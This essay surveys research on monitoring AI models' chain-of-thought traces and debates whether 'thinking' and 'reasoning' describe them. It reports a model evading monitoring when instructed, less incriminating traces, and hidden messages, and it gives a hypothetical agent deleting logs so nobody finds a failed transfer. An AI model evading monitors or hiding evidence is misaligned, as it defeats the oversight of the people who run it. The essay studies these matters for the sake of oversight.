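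According to the same summary, Guan and colleagues found across 13 evaluations that longer traces were generally easier to monitor and that asking the model follow-up questions helped substantially. Reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not noticeably reduce monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which introduced the work, adds that monitoring traces can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. This comparison matters more to a developer than whether the trace is complete, because without the trace the developer may have no view of the reasoning.

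In April 2026, the team published most of its datasets (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026), which let others test different kinds of model. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares an ordinary Gemma model with a version of Google's Gemma that generates text by a different method. DiffusionGemma's traces were shorter, which should have made them harder to monitor, but the two models scored about the same. The one published outcome-property dataset gave no result because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it. Such tests can measure how well a monitor detects misbehaviour only if the model misbehaves often enough.

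In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) avoid that difficulty by measuring the text itself. They had a language model rate whether a person could follow a trace and whether the trace contained all the reasoning needed to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly. However, a trace can contain a complete argument for an answer that the model reached some other way, so a high score is not evidence of faithfulness. Emmons and colleagues present the method as a way to track changes during development and say it can't replace tests with models that try to avoid detection.

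### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Later evidence was less encouraging than the result about reinforcement learning. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It can control its trace better and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial".

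OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits METR's earlier finding. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which people told the model to evade detection. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if those flags depended partly on the traces, less revealing traces would also have lowered the count.

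Both sides can find support in the decline. It shows that developers can't assume a monitor will work as well on the next model, so they have good reason not to make it the only safeguard. It also suggests that earlier traces contained a useful signal, since otherwise monitoring could not have declined much. OpenAI describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection and has extended it to all external use of Astra with tools. It has also called for ways to audit models without relying on traces.

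Astra's design has raised a further concern. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses a "looped" transformer, which passes activations through the same layers more than once. Looping weakens the argument from necessity because it lets a model do more steps in sequence before it writes a token. The experts who spoke to Fortune worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models could reason without readable steps. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

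Both sides oppose training traces to look good, the critics because it could deceive users and Korbak and colleagues because it could hide what a monitor needs to see. But Kambhampati and colleagues would let developers optimise traces for accuracy alone, even if the traces no longer consisted of words. Korbak and colleagues want developers to weigh any loss of monitorability before adopting such a design. If traces carry a useful safety signal, the critics' proposal would give it up for better answers.

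### When someone can check the solution

For some tasks, it is clearly better to check the solution, as the critics recommend, than to read the trace. A program can check whether a path through a maze reaches the goal, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof, however strange the trace before it.

Other checks on a model's work are incomplete. For example, a program may pass all its tests because it is correct, or because it returns the expected results only for those inputs. More tests or a careful reading of the code could expose the second case, but a trace containing a plan to satisfy only the tests would show the reviewer where to look.

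Often the user can't check the answer. Palod and colleagues deliberately studied people in that position, so the critics' advice would have helped their participants only if someone else had done the checking. An expert can review a legal argument or a diagnosis, but this may take nearly as long as doing the work without the model. A forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known.

Some of an agent's tool calls are irreversible, so checking the final result can come too late. Kambhampati and colleagues point to a system by Bhat and colleagues that checks an agent's steps as it runs. Without reading the trace, such a system could stop a payment above a set limit or a command that an administrator has forbidden.

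A permitted action can still be harmful in context. Suppose an agent freeing up space on a server is about to delete some old log files. It has permission to do so, and a rule that allows routine deletions wouldn't stop it. If the trace includes a statement that the logs record a failed transfer and that nobody should find them, a monitor has good reason to stop the deletion and alert a person, even if it can't show that the statement caused the command. If the only reason in the trace is that the files are old, the administrator still has to check what is in them.

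## Whether the words "thinking" and "reasoning" can be defended

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics". He argued that a programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND assumes what he ought to show, and may mislead many people, most of all himself. McDermott advised him to call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

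*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, gives another of McDermott's examples, a program that represents happiness by linking the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second label G1073, the program works exactly as before but no longer seems to contain any knowledge about happiness.

McDermott condemned such names only "until proven innocent", so evidence can justify a mental word. Some people defend these words as harmless shorthand. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) illustrates this defence with the engineers behind the Go program AlphaGo, who may say it "thought" it would win but know that it has no thoughts like a person's. Mitchell replies that the shorthand can still mislead the public and unconsciously influence experts.

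*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) uses the term "glosslighting" for using a familiar word that brings its everyday meaning to mind, while being able to retreat to a narrow technical definition if challenged. It gives as an example Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning, although its title says that the prompts elicit "Reasoning in Large Language Models". LaCroix and colleagues don't claim that people who do this intend to deceive.

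### Renaming "thinking", "aha moment" and "self-reflection"

McDermott's test gives different results for "thinking" and "reasoning". DeepSeek wrote that R1-Zero learned to solve tasks "with more thinking time". Replacing "thinking time" with "tokens" keeps the observation but removes the suggestion, made without evidence, that the extra tokens help because the model is thinking.

Calling something an "aha moment" is a narrower claim, that the model suddenly discovered something. The term is close to justified for the Python question on which R1's text and the probe's prediction changed together, but not for R1-Zero's famous passage, which doesn't identify any discovery.

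"Self-reflection" can mean looking over one's own work or looking into one's own mind. There is some evidence of the first, since OLMo-3 wrote "wait" more than twice as often after a planted error as after correct work. But the error was in the text, where a different model could also have found it, so the result isn't evidence for or against the second. LaCroix and colleagues describe a stricter test for what researchers call "introspection". A model passes if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model can't work out, even from the first model's training data.

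### Reasoning as a series of linked steps

Quanta Magazine describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. This definition doesn't mention brains or experience, so it covers anything that links steps in this way, just as we say that a calculator adds although it works nothing like a child counting on her fingers. A model that writes down the order of five cups after each swap, and takes its answer from the last line, would be reasoning under this definition.

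This defence doesn't depend on how human the text sounds. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Descartes considered the appropriate use of language the only reliable outward sign of thought. That view was reasonable when only people could hold a conversation, but language models learn from human writing, so they would sound human whether or not they think. *LLMorphism* (2026) accepts that their language resembles ours but questions whether similar language is evidence of similar cognition.

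The definition does require that the steps be valid (trace validity) and that the conclusion come from them (causal role). Researchers can test both. The maze models trained on swapped traces don't meet the definition, because their paths can't have come from their traces. Ordinary traces are harder to classify. Requiring every step to be sound would be too strict, since a student who makes a mistake in a proof has still reasoned, though badly. A looser standard would require only that most steps follow and that the answer depend on them. Many traces would probably meet it, but researchers have checked both conditions in very few.

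A model might also link steps internally without writing them down. DeepSeek-V3 did something like this when it recalled two atomic numbers and added them while processing a row of dots. "The model reasons" can therefore be true even when "the trace is its reasoning" is false. The critics' title disputes only the second claim, while people who defend the word "reasoning" by citing what models can do are usually defending the first.

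Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI went further when Quanta Magazine asked whether outside software such as Lean, a program that checks proofs, had helped with the unit distance problem. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he said, adding that humans don't use Lean when they reason. Working without outside help would support the claim that the model can reason, but a correct proof can't show that it reasons "like a human." Bubeck said that anyone could look at the chain of thought, but OpenAI had released a "rewritten summary" that two experts produced with Codex, another of its models, so readers can't judge how human the raw trace was.

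Melanie Mitchell takes an intermediate position. She told the magazine that reasoning models get better results, but that their text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside them. She compared them to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the structure of proteins, which is useful even though nobody knows what associations it relies on. She still wants "the right answer for the right reason", because people need grounds to trust a model, including in fields where they can't easily verify its answers. She thinks whether a model really reasons matters more for some uses than for others.

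### The comparison with human introspection

People's accounts of their own thinking are often wrong too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Sometimes people didn't know that something had influenced their response, or even that they had responded. Similarly, in the hint experiments, a hint changed a model's answer but the trace didn't mention it. Nobody concludes from the human studies that people don't think, so an unfaithful trace can't show that a model doesn't.

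This answers one bad argument against the word "thinking", but it is not evidence for the word. We have other reasons to believe that people think, including our own experience and centuries of observing what they do. For models, the trace is often the main evidence that people cite. *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces*, a blog post, uses the same 1977 paper to argue that if even people's accounts of their own thinking are unreliable, we have less reason to trust such accounts from models. Its author also doubts that models can learn to reason from people's written reasoning if people can't describe their own thinking accurately.

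The comparison is also inexact because Nisbett and Wilson mainly studied how people explain their responses. A trace comes before the answer and can help to produce it, so it is more like thinking aloud while solving a problem, or working on paper. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon distinguished thinking aloud from later answers to an experimenter's questions, and Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats their dispute with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of the polarised debate over introspection. Someone who writes 340 + 68 and then 408 may be unable to explain how she adds, but she has probably used the numbers on the page. Whether a model has used its trace in the same way has to be tested case by case and can't be inferred from the human studies.

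### Words that predict behaviour

Another defence is that mental words are justified if they help people predict what a machine will do. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), John McCarthy asks when it is right, or almost right, to talk about machines in this way. One of his examples is a cash machine that "thinks" a customer has too little money because it doesn't yet "know" about that morning's deposit. This description lets the customer predict that the machine will refuse a withdrawal now and allow one once the bank has recorded the deposit, without her having to understand the software or believe that the machine has an inner life.

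By this standard, a word can be useful for one purpose and misleading for another. "Effort" is a fair though imprecise guide if it means that traces should be longer on problems that take people longer. The word is misleading if it means that a model's longer traces are more careful and therefore more often right, since Wang found the opposite relationship between length and accuracy on the ARC puzzles.

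Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious recent use of such vocabulary in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They argue that reasoning models do better partly because their traces simulate a conversation between people with different personalities and expertise. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro examine responses to 8,262 problems. After adjusting for length, they found that R1's traces were about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to pose a question and then answer it, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective.

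Gemini also divided the traces into separate voices. It identified five in the trace for one chemistry problem, including a disagreeable but conscientious checker. Kim and colleagues tested this method by giving Gemini transcripts of 1,196 public debates without the speakers' names, and its estimates of the number of speakers correlated closely with the true numbers (0.86). But every debate had at least two speakers, and Gemini might also find several voices in a transcript of one person thinking aloud. The test therefore doesn't show that a trace is more like a group than like one person changing her mind. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one simulated mind imagining a discussion.

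### Tests of the "society of thought"

Kim and colleagues also tested whether conversational text improves accuracy. They split the activations of a distilled 8-billion-parameter R1 model into features and chose one that was active on words such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. They strengthened or weakened this feature while the model attempted 1,024 problems from the number game Countdown. Accuracy was 27.1% with the feature unchanged, 54.8% with it strengthened and 23.8% with it weakened.

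Strengthening the feature clearly helped, and much more than strengthening randomly chosen features did. It is less clear that conversation was the reason. Randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy only about 4 points more than other random features did. Weakening the chosen feature made all four measured conversational behaviours less common but lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, so the model's usual amount of conversation may not have contributed much. Strengthening it also added nearly six checks of a result against the target per trace, and in Countdown, trying and checking more combinations should raise accuracy on its own.

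In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two small models on either dialogues between several characters or monologues. Both sets covered the same problems and had correct answers. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only accuracy and format. The table shows the approximate percentage of Countdown problems each model solved.

| Model and training step | After dialogues | After monologues |
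|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, step 40 | 38 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40 | 18 |

This is a success for the predictive defence, because thinking of traces as conversations led the researchers to a training method that worked. But they might have reached the same method through a plainer description of the dialogues, as text with more proposals, objections and new attempts. The "four habits" study had already found that examples of checking and backtracking helped a Llama model. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare the dialogues with monologues that contain the same checks and failed attempts. If the dialogues still worked better, thinking of traces as conversations would have let researchers predict something that they could not have predicted from the plainer description.

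Some of the paper's other descriptions add little. For example, Qwen2.5-3B began writing sentences like "Maybe we can try using negative numbers" during reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues took the "we" as a sign that two simulated personas recognised themselves as a group, but mathematicians write "we" even when they work alone.

Kambhampati and colleagues object that analyses of this kind are often qualitative and don't connect the content of the tokens to the final result. The objection applies to the personality profiles but not to the two interventions, which tested how changing the conversational features of the model or its training affected accuracy. The critics also suggest that traces may imitate "cultural routines" in human writing, an idea from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's work on child development. Imitation could explain where the voices come from, but a copied routine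 can still help a model solve problems.

### "Intermediate tokens", "derivational traces" and "mumblings"

In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that humanlike terms for language models were becoming more common. They think these terms are often useful, but warn that the assumptions behind them, such as that models must reason in natural language, may limit research. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* calls for more accurate terms in journalism and public debate as well as in science.

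The term "intermediate tokens" is accurate because it describes only what the text is made of and where it appears. It therefore applies equally to a correct calculation and a row of dots. Someone reporting that a model wrote down a plan to delete logs also has to describe the content, and "the trace contains a plan to delete logs" does this without claiming that the model intended anything.

The critics' term, "derivational trace", is less neutral than they suggest. In computing, a trace is usually a record of what a program did, so a "derivational trace" is, taken literally, a record of how the system derived its answer. The critics doubt that the text is such a record. The term is particularly misleading for the maze models' swapped traces, which are derivations of other mazes' answers.

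The critics also write that R1 will "babble pages and pages" and refer to its "large-scale mumblings". These words are humanlike too, and they suggest that the text is careless or empty. McDermott's test also applies to unflattering names. If we call the text G0034 instead of mumbling, we still need experiments to learn whether it is useless, and some of those experiments found passages that changed the answer. Kambhampati's comparison of a trace to mumbling to jog the memory is a hypothesis, and the word "mumbling" is not evidence for it.

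The Quanta article finds wishful mnemonics throughout the field but still expects to keep using "reasoning", much as people use "horsepower" without believing that an engine contains horses. But "reasoning" has no agreed measure, whereas one horsepower is defined as about 746 watts. Some users also take the intermediate text as an account of how the model reached its answer, while buyers don't take "horsepower" as a description of how an engine works. A developer could make "reasoning" more like "horsepower" by stating which tests a trace must pass to count as reasoning and publishing how often the model's traces pass them.
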